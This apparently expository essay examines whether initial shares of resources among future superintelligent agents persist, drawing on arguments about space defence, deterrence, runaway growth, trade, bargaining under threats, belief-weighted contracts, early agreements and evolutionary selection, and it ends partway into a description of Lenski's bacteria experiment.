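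The critique replies that even a small push takes a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for a projectile weighing a million tonnes. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of light speed takes more than 10^26 joules, so by this measure k is still about a million. The true figure would be lower, since the defender also has to maintain sensors and lasers everywhere and may have to deal with swarms of decoys.

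An invasion fleet faces the further problem of stopping. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invaders can't expect to find braking equipment at their destination. They have to carry their braking fuel, and then need still more energy to accelerate that fuel. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need to weigh 4.4 tonnes for every tonne it brought to rest from 90% of light speed. From 99%, it would need to weigh 14 tonnes. Wiblin adds that the exhaust would give the fleet away for thousands of years, and that the invaders would then have to fight an entire galaxy's industry with no supplies from home. (A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, but the critique notes that it would glow too.)

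A cautious defender would spread out. Millidge proposes taking hydrogen out of stars to power billions of small, moving habitats. Armies already use the same idea on a much smaller scale. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in space towards the defender.

If Millidge is right, whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. Shares would then be secure once the race ended, but agents wouldn't regain anything they had lost during the race or on Earth beforehand.

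### Where attackers do better

Distance gives much less protection within a galaxy. A projectile launched from the nearest star to the Sun at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and one at 99% would give only about two weeks. Agents that started on the same planet might share star systems, factories and computers, in which case distance wouldn't protect them at all.

Holding too little territory can be dangerous. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that an AI confined to Earth couldn't protect the planet from a rival with the resources of space. The rival could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or send a large asteroid towards it. Ordinary spacecraft would be less of a threat, according to a comment in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, because defenders could see them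 for days or even months before they arrived.

The defenders in Millidge's model are also unusually well prepared. He accepts that a young civilisation clustered around a few stars could be highly vulnerable. According to the critique, his conclusion is circular because it assumes two equal sides, while real rivals would usually be unequal. A stronger attacker can still win when k is high, although it may not gain more than it loses.

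Dispersal can also reduce the defender's output, because the most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with huge structures that can't dodge. If moving habitats produce 30% less than such structures, the defender loses 30% of its output before building any weapons. If a small probe can land unnoticed and build weapons from local materials, or a device that takes few resources to build can make a star explode, the attacker no longer has to send much across space, and in the worst case k would be below 1.

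Assadi mentions that the universe's expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, after which rivals in different groups can no longer attack each other. Galaxies in the same group, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, will remain within reach, so distance alone will never protect rivals within a group from each other.

### Peace through fear

Deterrence can keep the peace even when defence is hopeless. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist quoted by Nautilus, argues that planets might avoid war for the same reason that nuclear powers have. Space settlements are so fragile that one hole in a dome could kill thousands, so an attacker would risk heavy losses from retaliation.

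Suppose each unit that a victim spends on revenge destroys m units of the attacker's property. If the victim spends f on weapons that will survive the first strike, an attack costs the aggressor mf and gains it at most h − f. The victim can therefore deter a profit-seeker by spending

f = h / (m + 1),

which has the same form as the formula for defence. If destruction is so cheap that m is 99, even a small holder can buy safety with 1% of what it has.

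The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if it cares about its property and the victim can tell who attacked. An agent that only expands, and has abandoned everything behind it, may have almost nothing to lose. A probe that drifted between stars for a million years might not reveal who sent it. An agent that values particular forests is also easier to deter than one that builds telescopes and would rebuild them elsewhere, so deterrence may favour some preferences over others.

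Deterrence must also keep working for a very long time. If the chance of a breakdown is 0.1% per century, the chance of getting through a million years without one is about 1 in 22,000.

### Outgrowing everyone without a war

Secure borders make growth before the frontier closes more important, because whoever leads at that point may keep the lead forever. A country might gain that lead without conquering anyone. Tom Davidson asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything just by growing faster.

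Today, economies can't use extra output to create more workers quickly. With AI and robots that can do all human work, they could, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got bigger. A simple equation shows how much this matters:

dY/dt = cY^a,

where Y is output, t is time, and c and a are constants. If a is 1, every economy grows at the same percentage rate and the shares stay the same. If a is greater than 1, there are increasing returns, so larger economies grow faster.

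Davidson's illustration has an a of 2. Let telescope-builders start with an output of 60, growing at 6% a year, and gardeners with 40, growing at 4%. After 15 years, telescope-builders produce 600 and gardeners 100, so the telescope-builders' share has risen from 60% to 86%. A year and a half later, it is 98%. (Soon after that, the equation makes their output infinite, so real growth would have to slow down before then.)

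Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If a is 0.5, the gardeners' share rises from 40% to 49% by the time the telescope-builders' output has grown a hundredfold. This kind of growth preserves the initial shares only if a is exactly 1.

Trade weakens the case for a runaway leader, because an economy can benefit from the size of its partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely among themselves, they could outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in size relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, but a country whose economy doubled every few weeks might soon recover.

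Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy inventions that the leader spent years developing, and the leader's own companies would want to sell those inventions abroad. He tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought this would be easier than Davidson suggests, because superintelligent AIs would keep secrets better than humans. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then win, provided the others didn't attack it or impose a crushing trade embargo.

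A group that outgrows everyone else may have trouble staying together. If 51 of 100 equal agents form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Agents that foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could solve the problem. A bloc of only gardeners, for instance, could exclude telescope-builders without giving its members an obvious reason to split again. Which agents get left behind would then depend directly on their preferences.

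Any lead in technology should disappear once there is nothing left to invent and the others have caught up. But before then, the leader could use it to gain a permanent lead in resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of a vastly larger supply while it was still ahead.

### Can stability last?

MacAskill argues that the constant upheaval of the past is a poor guide to the future. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Past rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and inventions upset the balance of power. Advanced AI could preserve a ruler's values indefinitely, and a civilisation that had discovered everything important would face no more technological surprises.

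If star systems are also easy to defend, the way agents first divide them could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final allocation would still depend heavily on the first one.

Lasting security does not require perfect security at the start. A government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. As with repeated redesigns of a mind, this works only if the risk of failure shrinks fast enough from one period to the next.

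A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that several lasting institutions with conflicting values might exist. These institutions could fight until one destroyed another, and some might choose to create successors unlike themselves. Natural selection would then continue, perhaps on a much longer timescale than on Earth.

Defence dominance partly answers this objection by making conquest unprofitable. But institutions can also collapse from within. Suppose 1% of gardener institutions and 0.5% of telescope-builder institutions collapse every million years, and the survivors take over the abandoned territory in proportion to what they already hold. Gardeners who started with 70% of the territory would have about 1.5% after a billion years, even if no one attacked anyone. To keep their share, they would need to make collapse extremely rare or ensure that whoever takes over their territory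 still wants gardens.

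## Do fixed shares of resources mean fixed outcomes?

Suppose gardeners own 70% of the reachable universe, telescope-builders own the other 30%, and neither group will ever take anything from the other. If each group uses its own share and ignores the other group, 70% of the reachable universe becomes gardens and 30% becomes telescopes.

Agents with secure property can still trade, threaten each other, or start joint projects and argue about how to run them. They can also change their minds about what they want to build. As a result, an agent with 1% of the resources may get nearly everything it wants, while the agents with the other 99% may get only half of what they want.

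### What a small owner can buy

Suppose the reachable universe contains 1,000 equal galaxies. Telescope-builders own 990 of them, including the Milky Way, and value every galaxy equally, so their utility is linear in resources. Gardeners own the other ten, which are distant, but care mostly about the Milky Way because plants evolved there. Turning it into a garden would give them 95% of everything they want. The other 5% depends on how many of the remaining 999 galaxies they own.

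The gardeners offer nine of their galaxies for the Milky Way:

| | Gardeners' galaxies | Gardeners' satisfaction | Telescope-builders' galaxies | Telescope-builders' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trade | 10 | 0.05% | 990 | 99% |
| With the trade | 2 | 95% | 998 | 99.8% |

Both groups gain. The gardeners started with 1% of the resources and ended up with 95% of what they wanted. The trade could have been settled at anything from just over one galaxy to all ten, depending on how well each side bargained.

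The trade works because the two groups value particular galaxies differently. If the gardeners had been content with any galaxy at all, they would already have had one. If all resources are alike and nothing is uncertain, whatever one owner gains the other loses, even if one is nearly satisfied and the other never will be.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such bargains in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect owners to keep differing over which resources they value, where and how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept. An owner may also care about what happens on other people's land. If most agents are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, and treating those minds well takes few resources, a minority that does care could offer the majority something in return for treating them well.

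Sometimes the same resources can serve two owners. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, and the two might agree to create a society of blissful, wise people. Suppose each group owns half the universe and, by each group's standards, the combined society is 80% as good as the one it would have built alone with the same resources. By sharing everything, each group gets 80% of what it could have had with the whole universe, instead of 50%. If the combined society were only 40% as good, each group would do better to keep to its own half.

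MacAskill and Moorhouse think large gains from trade are unlikely when both owners have linear preferences and don't discount the future. Each will want whatever produces the most value per unit of resources by its own standards, and the best design for one will probably be nearly worthless to the other. Similar preferences can make trade harder. For example, two groups that worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that mostly cares about nature.

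Trade therefore helps agents that are easily satisfied much more than agents that always want more. The initial distribution still strongly influences the outcome, but the shares alone are not enough to predict it.

### The power to destroy everything

Christiano considered a case in which 1% of agents can destroy everything and demand an even split. In 1950, John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get without a deal.

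Let x be the minority's share after bargaining, and suppose both sides have linear preferences. If both sides simply keep what they own when talks fail, their gains are x − 0.01 and 0.01 − x. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so x stays at 1%. If everything is destroyed when talks fail, the product is

x × (1 − x),

which is greatest when x is 0.5. The initial share of 1% has dropped out of the calculation. (If the other 99% bargain as 99 separate groups of equal size, each able to destroy everything, the rule gives all 100 groups 1% each. Uniting against the threat would actually make the majority worse off.)

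The majority might refuse to give in, since the minority would lose everything too if it carried out the threat. Let p be the majority's probability that the threat is real. Refusing leaves the majority with an expected share of 0.99 × (1 − p), and giving in leaves it with 0.5, so it should refuse unless p is above about 49.5%. The threat is most believable from agents that have bound themselves to carry it out, or that would be content with an empty universe.

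Less drastic threats can work too. If one agent cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. The first then loses resources if it agrees, and the animals are mistreated if it refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that agents with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

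Carrying out a few could be worse. Suppose agents spend 1% of all resources on it, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on gardens does good. The harm from that 1% would outweigh the good from the other 99%, even if no agent's share of resources has changed.

### Commitments, and ways to make conflict cheaper

An agent can try to make threats pointless by committing never to give in. A rival that knows about the commitment, and wants only to profit, then has no reason to threaten. But the rival may already have committed to carrying out its threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit before they discover that their demands add up to 120%.

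The agents could commit conditionally and back down if the other side has already committed. But an agent known to back down invites higher demands, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach in 2022, called *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever bargaining strategies they started with. For instance, two agents could agree to bargain exactly as they would have anyway but, if bargaining fails, to simulate a war and accept the result. The winner gets what it would have won in a real war, and no resources are destroyed in fighting.

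An agent can also give its successor a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a gardener builds a successor that hates seeing a certain pattern carved on a barren moon slightly more than it hates losing its gardens. If a rival wants to extort land, its best threat is then to carve the pattern. The successor gives in exactly as often as the gardener would have, but if the rival carries out the threat, the gardens survive.

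These methods make failed bargaining less destructive but are designed not to change either side's bargaining power. If the 1% in Christiano's case could have extorted half the universe with a real bomb, it would still get half with a harmless substitute, so the majority's initial share is no safer than before.

Agents may also refuse to use safe improvements. If agents simulate wars instead of fighting them, an agent may demand more because it has less to lose, and rivals that foresee this may not take part. Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt and have to bargain over it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that each agent would prefer to join a certain scheme of this kind. The proof assumes that agents can check how others would have acted in different circumstances, and that they hold particular beliefs about those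 who don't join.

A careless early decision could rule out these schemes. For example, a developer who wants to keep an AI under control might reasonably forbid it to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

Another option is to agree on shares and ban the weapon before anyone has it. Suppose 100 groups each own 1%, and each is equally likely to be the one that gets the weapon and extorts half of everything. A group's expected share is 1% with or without the ban. Groups that dislike risk will prefer the ban, and even those that don't mind risk will prefer it if there's any chance of the weapon going off. But a group that secretly expects to get the weapon first has a reason not to sign. The others also need a way to enforce the ban, which is hard when there is no authority over the groups.

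### Agreements that settle bets

Agents can avoid many of these problems by building one machine to manage everything for all of them, but they then have to decide how much weight it gives each of them. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would benefit one party without hurting another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties share the same beliefs, a machine with such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

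The AI researchers Critch and Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that the weights have to change if the parties' beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

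Both prefer the bet, although neither cares about the colour of the cake. A robot with fixed weights can't offer the bet, because the colour doesn't affect the sum it maximises. Even if the robot uses the colour to break ties, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

In general, after the machine has made observations o₁ to oₜ, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o₁, ..., oₜ) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o₁, ..., oₜ) × E₂[U₂].

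Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and Pᵢ is the probability that party i assigned in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is party i's expected utility under its own beliefs. A party therefore gains weight relative to another when it predicts the observations more accurately.

Suppose gardeners start with a weight of 0.7 and telescope-builders with 0.3, and the machine surveys two distant galaxies for aliens. Gardeners think each survey has a 20% chance of finding some, and telescope-builders think the chance is 60%. Both groups treat the surveys as independent.

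1. The machine finds aliens in the first galaxy. The gardeners' weight becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the telescope-builders' becomes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 44% and 56%.
2. It finds aliens in the second galaxy too. The weights become 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028 and 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108, or 21% and 79%.

If neither galaxy had contained aliens, the gardeners would have had 90%. Both groups are happy to sign because each trusts its own predictions. Before the first survey, the gardeners expect their weight to rise from 70% to about 75% on average, and the telescope-builders expect theirs to rise from 30% to about 41%.

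If both groups have logarithmic utility, the machine divides resources in proportion to these weights, so the contract has the same effect as the betting markets that reward accurate investors. If both have linear utility and value the whole universe equally, the group with more weight gets everything. In this example, the telescope-builders would get everything after two discoveries of aliens, even though they started with less than half the weight.

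Such a contract makes the outcome depend on initial beliefs as well as initial preferences. Superintelligences with the same evidence may agree about most things, which would keep the weights nearly fixed. They are more likely to bet heavily on questions with little evidence, such as how common aliens are.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) presents the same result and lists several difficulties. Pareto-optimality doesn't determine what the starting weights should be, and a machine that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal. The parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob knows something she doesn't, she may want to change her mind instead of betting, or give up some weight in return for his information. Either of them may also lie about their beliefs or about how well they could do without a deal. Once the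 machine has settled a bet, the loser might want to abandon the contract.

### Preferences that depend on further thought

Critch also noted that someone whose priorities shifted in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. Some agents do want to discover such an answer. For example, a gardener might want gardens only provisionally, and ultimately want whatever it would choose after thinking for a million years.

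The gardener's initial preferences then fix a process but not its result. Two identical gardeners might hear the same arguments in different orders and end up wanting different things, so their initial preferences don't settle the outcome. A gardener and a telescope-builder might also find the same argument convincing and end up wanting the same thing, in which case the initial difference between them stops mattering.

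MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would both converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to choose what to do with them. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

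They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. This assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. People walking down into the same valley would get closer as they went, and nobody knows whether moral arguments similarly lead people toward the same conclusions.

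If objective moral truths exist, they could lead people with different preferences to agree. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the truth might seem so alien that many people would ignore it or avoid learning it. They also see little reason for different people to agree on every detail if there are no such truths. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kind of mind should have them.

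Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers that never question their basic beliefs, as politicians often do. They might also reject good advice. For example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after enough moral reflection, you would give the money to strangers instead.

Wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only a limited amount for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this only mildly encouraging. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

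They put more hope in a minority that finds the right values and trades with everyone else. They roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant way, about one in 100 people with nearly linear preferences would be. Trade can help this minority achieve a great deal if the right values are easy to satisfy. If the right values are linear, the minority may get only about what its own share of resources can buy. Threats could undo much of the benefit in either case, and the minority can't trade at all if a few people hold all the power and none of them shares its values. A majority could also ban activities that only the minority values.

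MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments. The new estimate is a personal judgement that relies on an earlier argument that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, people wouldn't have to agree so precisely.

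The timing of a bargain also matters. People who bargain while fairly poor may be content with a few things they badly need. Once they have those and are extremely rich, they may be left with only a linear desire for more, which is much harder to satisfy. Bargaining at different times can therefore give different results even if every agent's preferences stay the same.

### Dividing the universe early

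Agents that want to reflect have reason to put off permanent decisions. But some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a cautious case for allowing some of these bargains before AI progress resolves the uncertainty.

In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Both have logarithmic utility, so a power with a probability p of winning values the gamble as much as a guaranteed

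10^(4p) units.

At even odds, each power needs only 100 units to be as well off as if it gambled. Together they need 200, and an agreement gives them another 9,800 to share. This surplus falls to 6,016 if one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, and to 879 if it rises to 99%.

Suppose both powers know that by next year one of them will have a 90% chance, and either could be the one. If they wait, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever power it is. More generally, Forethought shows that if both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally, they should always expect the surplus to shrink. The side that is behind can offer the other enough of today's larger surplus to make signing now better for both.

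An agreement like this replaces a gamble with a fixed split, so it would help the initial distribution determine what each side actually gets, not just what it gets on average. But it relies on the powers disliking risk. If one of them had linear utility, it would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and refuse anything less. The other would accept anything above 100, so the power with linear utility would end up with at least half and possibly almost everything.

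Overconfidence could prevent a deal. If both sides thought they had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide. An equal split would satisfy both only if neither thought its chance of winning was above about 92.5%.

Individuals could also trade risks. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space turns out to be rich and ten if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie has linear utility, so she values every extra unit equally. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values each extra unit less the more he has. If Bob promises her 30 units in the rich case and she promises him eight in the poor one, her average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls to 44, but he gains security, and he values his new position as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

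People could bet on moral questions in a similar way. Someone who thinks resources would do far more good if a certain moral theory is true could make a bet that gives them more resources if it is true and fewer if it is false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being true, winning a bet at fair odds could multiply their resources by at most about ten, however much more good those resources would do. The two sides would also need a judge they both trusted, such as an AI model they had chosen in advance.

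The main objection is that people might sign away enormous resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately at very low prices. A bad deal over galaxies could be even harder to recover from, because people may no longer be able to earn anything back by working.

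Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, letting a trusted future model cancel deals that were clearly unwise, or limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claims. These safeguards would also block some good deals. A deal between two great powers could also leave out every other country. The usual argument for voluntary bargains is that both sides gain and nobody else loses, but this doesn't apply when two powers divide up what others might have claimed.

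Superintelligences could agree early on who owns what without settling how each owner will use its share. Gardeners and telescope-builders could divide the galaxies now and spend the next million years deciding what to do with them. For this to work, the agreement would need to let owners keep trading, because an owner that changes its mind may want somebody else's galaxy.

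## If selection never stops, does the starting point still matter?

The preferences of gardeners and telescope-builders may never stop changing. If checking successors always takes resources, and there is always another kind of mind worth building, then competition will determine what the agents alive in a billion years want. The starting mix still matters unless competition leads to the same preferences from every starting point.

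### Dropping whatever doesn't pay

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes two ways competition could remove most of what people value. In one, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because the modules do each task better. The most productive arrangements end up as collections of modules, none of which is conscious, and a society made up of them could still be cleverer than ours.

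In his other scenario, agents remain conscious but have no leisure. Humour, art, dancing and conversation may have spread among humans partly because they advertised health and intelligence to possible mates and allies. If these activities stop helping anyone compete, agents that skip them will grow faster than agents that don't, until only endless dull work remains. Bostrom offered both scenarios as possibilities, to explain why somebody might want a singleton to control evolution.

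Scott Alexander made the same fear famous in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He imagined an island where rats make art while food is plentiful. Once the population reaches the most the island can feed, one group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its young die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out. Whenever agents can give up something they value to compete better, those that do so replace those that don't. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up.

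Alexander listed four restraints on this process. Sometimes there are resources to spare. Bodies have limits, so a slave-owner who never lets his slaves sleep gets less work out of them. Businesses have to please customers and workers. And people can agree on rules and enforce them. He expected technology to weaken most of these restraints. Minds that can copy themselves in minutes will soon use up any spare resources. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to pay its pickers enough to keep them, but only until somebody builds a robot that picks coffee.

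One of his examples shows how hard it can be to tell which values compete best. Quiverfull is a Christian movement that favours very large families. If its members start as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everybody else has two, they should be a majority in three generations. But by the movement's own account, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, each couple raises only 1.6 children who stay, and the movement shrinks by a fifth every generation. Even with a high birth rate, a set of values declines if too few children keep it, although machines that copy themselves exactly might not have this problem.

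*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander assumes too much selfishness, and that people who were 95% selfish instead of 100% would avoid many of the traps he describes. Suppose 100 fish farms share a lake, and a filter costs its owner 5 but saves every farm 1, including the owner's. A completely selfish owner won't buy one. An owner who values each neighbour's gain at 5% of their own values the filter at 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and buys it. If every owner does, each farm pays 5 and gains 100.

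This solves the problem for the present owners but not for later ones. A farm without a filter gets the same clean water as its neighbours but ends up 5 ahead because it hasn't paid for one. If richer farms start more new farms, and the new farms copy the old ones, owners who don't care about their neighbours will become more common. A fine of more than 5 would prevent this, so a little unselfishness lasts only if it also leads owners to set up and enforce the fine.

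### Descendants who want what competition requires

Hanson agrees that competition will keep changing what our descendants want, but he doesn't share Alexander's horror. He pointed out in reply that life has competed for four billion years without losing everything of value, and he judged that most creatures with brains have had lives worth living. They usually got much of what they wanted because their wants changed with their circumstances. If people come to communicate only by text and lose most of their interest in music, he doesn't think that would be terrible.

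His evidence comes from animals that couldn't redesign their own minds, a limit Alexander expects technology to remove. It also depends on a judgement about animal lives, since someone who thinks most wild animals experience more suffering than pleasure could see the same four billion years as a warning.

Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. One speaker, Robin, says that farming once forced people to accept hierarchy and obedience, and that wealth now lets them return to some forager habits. His most confident prediction is that descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Another, Katja, replies by distinguishing two kinds of change. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy a different food, but she would mind ceasing to care whether she enjoyed her food. Asked for a change that worries her, she suggests AIs that want only profit, and Robin answers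 that people already want profit.

A gardener could make Katja's distinction too. It might accept that its successors will prefer orchids to roses but object if they want only to own as much land as possible.

Hanson predicts that competition will eventually favour agents that understand evolution and directly want descendants, and that preferences will then stop changing. Past animals wanted food, warmth and sex, which led to offspring only in the right surroundings, whereas an agent that understands evolution and directly wants descendants can adapt its behaviour to any surroundings. The descendants of gardeners and telescope-builders would all want more descendants and would have little use for gardens or telescopes. The starting mix of preferences could still affect whose descendants filled the universe, but not what they built there.

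A reader of Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) warned that "more descendants" is too simple a measure. Genes also spread when an animal helps its relatives, so biologists count those effects as well. The right measure is even less clear for agents that can copy, edit and merge their minds. One agent might count only exact copies of itself, while another counts anything built to its design. If both measures serve equally well in competition, which one an agent uses could depend on an early accident.

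In a note added to the same essay, Hanson allowed for a gentler result. There may be many equilibria, meaning states that competition does not tend to change. In some of them, the behaviour that leaves the most descendants might also satisfy other values. He thought the conditions for such a state could be hard to maintain over long periods, and that the state itself might drift.

### A tipping point

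If there are several equilibria, the starting point can determine which one a population reaches. Suppose gardeners do business by one set of rules and telescope-builders by another. Two gardeners who meet earn 2 each. Two telescope-builders earn only 1 each, because their rules are clumsier. A gardener and a telescope-builder can't agree on anything, so both earn nothing. Agents meet at random and leave copies in proportion to what they earn.

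If gardeners are a fraction x of the population, a gardener earns 2x on average and a telescope-builder earns 1 − x. These are equal when x is one third. Above a third, gardeners earn more, so their share grows, which widens their advantage. Below a third, the same process favors telescope-builders.

The ratio of gardeners to telescope-builders, r, changes from one generation to the next by

r(t+1) = 2 × r(t)².

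This rule turns a tiny difference into a complete one:

| Generation | Gardeners, starting from 32% | Gardeners, starting from 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 34% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 16% | 45% |
| 6 | 1% | 77% |
| 8 | practically none | 99.9% |

Although selection is strong throughout, the starting point still matters, but only in whether gardeners begin above or below one third. Gardeners end up with everything whether they begin with 34% or 90%. If they begin with 32%, selection takes the population to the worse set of rules, even though everybody would earn twice as much under the better one.

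Random errors can eventually undo this. Suppose only ten agents are competing, and each generation they all adopt whichever rules did better last time, except that each has a 10% chance of choosing the other set by mistake. When everyone uses the telescope-builders' rules, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the population to the better rules, which happens about once in 78 generations. Switching back takes seven mistakes, which happens about once in 110,000 generations. In the long run, the ten agents spend more than 99.9% of their time under the better rules, whichever rules they started with.

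Tipping a population of 1,000 to the better rules would take 334 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait would be more than 10^80 generations. The effect of the starting point would therefore disappear eventually, but not within any period that matters. Superintelligences that understood the table could switch much sooner by agreeing to do so on the same day, provided they cared only about their earnings. If the two sets of rules came from what each group ultimately wants, the telescope-builders would have to give up telescopes to switch.

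### When nobody is the best competitor

The idea that preferences converge on whatever competes best assumes that one set of preferences competes best overall. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, there may be no final winner.

Let a, b and c be the shares of the three types, and suppose that each type gains from meeting the type it beats exactly as much as it loses to the type that beats it. The shares then change according to

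da/dt = a(b − c), db/dt = b(c − a), dc/dt = c(a − b).

When A is common, B shrinks. C, which B normally holds down, then grows and starts to beat A. Each type becomes the most common in turn. The proportional growth rates of the three types always add up to zero, so the product a × b × c never changes.

That product never changes, so the starting shares permanently determine how widely each type's share swings. If the types start at 50%, 30% and 20%, each swings forever between about 18% and 52%. If they start at 90%, 9% and 1%, each swings between about 0.3% and 94%. Over a long enough time, though, every type averages exactly one third in both cases, so the starting shares don't affect the long-run average.

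This balance is delicate. If losing hurts more than winning helps, the swings grow until one type has only a few members left, and bad luck can wipe it out. If A dies out, B takes over because it beats C, even though B was no stronger than the others. If winning helps more than losing hurts, the swings shrink and the three types settle at a third each from any start.

Such cycles exist in nature. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described one among male side-blotched lizards in California, whose three throat colours go with three ways of finding mates. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported an experiment with three strains of bacteria. One makes a poison, one is vulnerable to it, and one resists it but grows more slowly than the vulnerable strain and faster than the poisonous one. All three survived on a plate, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours. Only the resistant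 strain survived in a shaken flask, where all the bacteria mix. Superintelligences spread across galaxies would also compete mostly with their neighbours, so distance may preserve some variety among them.

Variety can also last because success has drawbacks. Millidge points to plankton, which compete fiercely in nearly uniform water but have not converged on a single best form. An organism that uses more energy for speed has less for defence. When one species becomes common, others do well by specialising in exploiting or resisting it. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because a type's success depends on how common it is. Every new species also creates openings for more.

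Different preferences can coexist indefinitely without keeping their original shares of resources. Suppose gardeners grow faster than telescope-builders when gardeners hold less than 30% of the resources, and slower when they hold more. Both preferences will survive, and gardeners will end up with 30% whether they start with 5% or 95%.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that is roughly like rerunning the history of life to find out how much depended on chance. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from practically identical ancestors, in separate flasks with the same food. Each day researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The experiment has passed 80,000 generations.

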